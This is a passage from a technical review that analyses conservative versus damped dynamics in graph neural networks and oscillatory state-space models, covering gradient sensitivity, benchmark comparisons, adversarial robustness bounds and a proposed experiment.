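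Heilig and colleagues claim that, without R and F, the sensitivity of each node's final state to its own earlier state has norm at least 1. The bound is correct for the state of the whole graph but not for a single node. Two connected nodes with tanh activation and no bias give a counterexample when the weights are W = I for a node's own state and V = 0.1I for its neighbour's. Near the origin, the sum and the difference of the two states rotate at frequencies 1.21 and 0.81. The sensitivity of the first node to its own initial state has norm |cos(0.2t)|, which is zero at t ≈ 7.9, when all of the signal has moved to the neighbour. The proof is wrong because its chain rule leaves out the paths through other nodes.

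In a simulation with random weights on the graph of a carbon-60 molecule, the measured sensitivities stayed above 1. Over 1,000 layers, they also grew roughly exponentially with the distance to the last layer. This growth keeps gradients from vanishing but amplifies perturbations. Heilig and colleagues suggest limiting it by regularizing the weights or normalizing the sum over neighbours.

They compared the conservative network with the full one on the three tasks used for the antisymmetric graph network (shortest paths, eccentricity and diameter) and on two benchmarks with peptide molecules.

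| Task | Measure | Conservative | With damping and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | log₁₀ of mean squared error | −3.05 | −4.30 |
| Eccentricity | log₁₀ of mean squared error | −0.72 | about −0.93 |
| Peptide function | average precision, higher is better | 0.696 | 0.701 |
| Peptide structure | mean absolute error | 0.258 | 0.247 |

The full network's error was 18 times smaller than the conservative network's on shortest paths and about 1.6 times smaller on eccentricity. The reported averages imply almost no difference on diameter, and the difference on peptide function is within the spread between training runs. Heilig and colleagues attribute the gains to the full network's ability to filter out noisy information, and argue that counting distances does not require constant energy. The full network also has the force F, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of damping.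 HANG, which also conserves energy, did worse than the conservative network on all three distance tasks, so conservation alone does not explain good long-range performance.

For the damped network, Heilig and colleagues prove that the sensitivity over a single layer is at least 1 minus a constant times the step size, and they conclude that a small enough step controls the effect of the damping. But over a fixed total time, smaller steps require more layers, and losses compound across layers. Losing 1% in each of 1,000 layers, for example, would leave about 0.004% of a signal.

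The damping acts only on the momentum, so it does not provide a robustness bound. For H = (c₁p² + c₂q²)/2 with a constant damping coefficient R and no force, the Jacobian has rows (−Rc₁, −c₂) and (c₁, 0). The determinant of its symmetric part is −(c₁ − c₂)²/4. When c₁ ≠ c₂, this is negative, so the symmetric part has a positive eigenvalue however large R is, and some trajectories initially move apart. The learned force can add to this growth.

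### Learned damping in sequence models

Oscillatory state-space models allow a cleaner comparison, because their conservative and damped versions differ in little else. Rusch and Rus, who built the energy-conserving and the dissipative implicit version of LinOSS, report that explicit discretizations made the hidden states explode during training. D-LinOSS, by Boyer and colleagues, keeps the semi-implicit scheme but learns a damping coefficient g ≥ 0 for each spring. It evaluates the damping at the new velocity, so that one step multiplies an oscillating mode by

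1/√(1 + hg).

This factor never exceeds 1, however large g becomes, unlike the factor 1 − hγ of forward Euler. Boyer and colleagues start training with factors between 0.9 and 1 and limit each spring's stiffness to the range where the formula holds.

| Task | Measure | Conserving | Implicit | Learned damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six classification datasets | mean accuracy | 65.0% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
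| EigenWorms, one of the six, 17,984 steps | accuracy | 80.0% | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Heart rate from wearable sensors, about 50,000 steps | mean squared error | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| Weather, 720 hours ahead | mean absolute error | 0.508 | 0.528 | 0.486 |
| Exponential decay, synthetic | root-mean-square error | 0.00245 | 0.00080 | 0.00008 |

The averages over the six datasets depend heavily on EigenWorms, where the task is to classify worms by their movements. On the other five, the means are 61.9%, 62.3% and 62.9%, and the standard deviations between runs are often several points. The synthetic task favours learned damping because its target shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step without oscillating, and neither LinOSS version can reproduce that with a single spring. The ranking reversed on simulated frictionless oscillation, where the conserving version's error was less than an eighth of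 the implicit version's by the end of the test interval.

These results show that a model can lose energy and still learn from very long sequences, partly because its springs lose energy at different rates. Rusch and Rus draw the initial stiffnesses uniformly between 0 and 1, with h = 1. In the implicit version, a spring of stiffness 1 retains a fraction 2^(−50,000) of its amplitude after 100,000 steps, but the average over all springs is 1/49,999. The softest springs, which lose almost nothing, account for nearly all of this average. But a robustness bound must cover the worst direction, so the soft springs that preserve the gradients also keep the bound from falling.

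Damping has a clearer benefit in sequence models, where an attacker can change the input at every step. For example, suppose an input u pushes a spring of stiffness 1, so that x″ + gx′ + x = u. If the perturbation oscillates at the spring's own frequency, its effect accumulates. Over 1,000 units of time without damping, the output change can be more than 280 times as large as the input change, measured by the root of the summed squares over time. With g = 0.1, the factor is at most about 10 for inputs of any length. A lower limit on g would therefore bound each linear layer's gain regardless of sequence length.

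None of the three papers reports a certified radius. A bound for the linear layers of LinOSS would not be enough to certify one, because there are gated linear units between those layers. Each unit multiplies one linear function of its input by a sigmoid of another, and this product has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the input is bounded.

### An experiment on the trade-off

No published comparison varies the damping while measuring both the certificate and the gradients. A suitable experiment would train the flow σ(Ay + b) − γy on images, with a hard limit on ‖A‖, an input layer of known norm and layers whose discretization has a proven bound. It would vary γ from 0 to twice m‖A‖/2 at each of several values of ‖A‖T. At each setting, it would measure clean accuracy, certified accuracy at fixed radii, accuracy under adaptive attacks and the full range of singular values of Φ, over enough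 training runs to show the spread. The controls would be a network without the flow and a non-expansive network of equal size.

If certified accuracy rises with γ at fixed ‖A‖T, the trained network shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks class differences. If certified accuracy stays level while the leads shrink in proportion to L, damping has only rescaled the features. Repeating the experiment on images read pixel by pixel would show at what γ the early gradients become too small to train on, and whether certified accuracy peaks before then.
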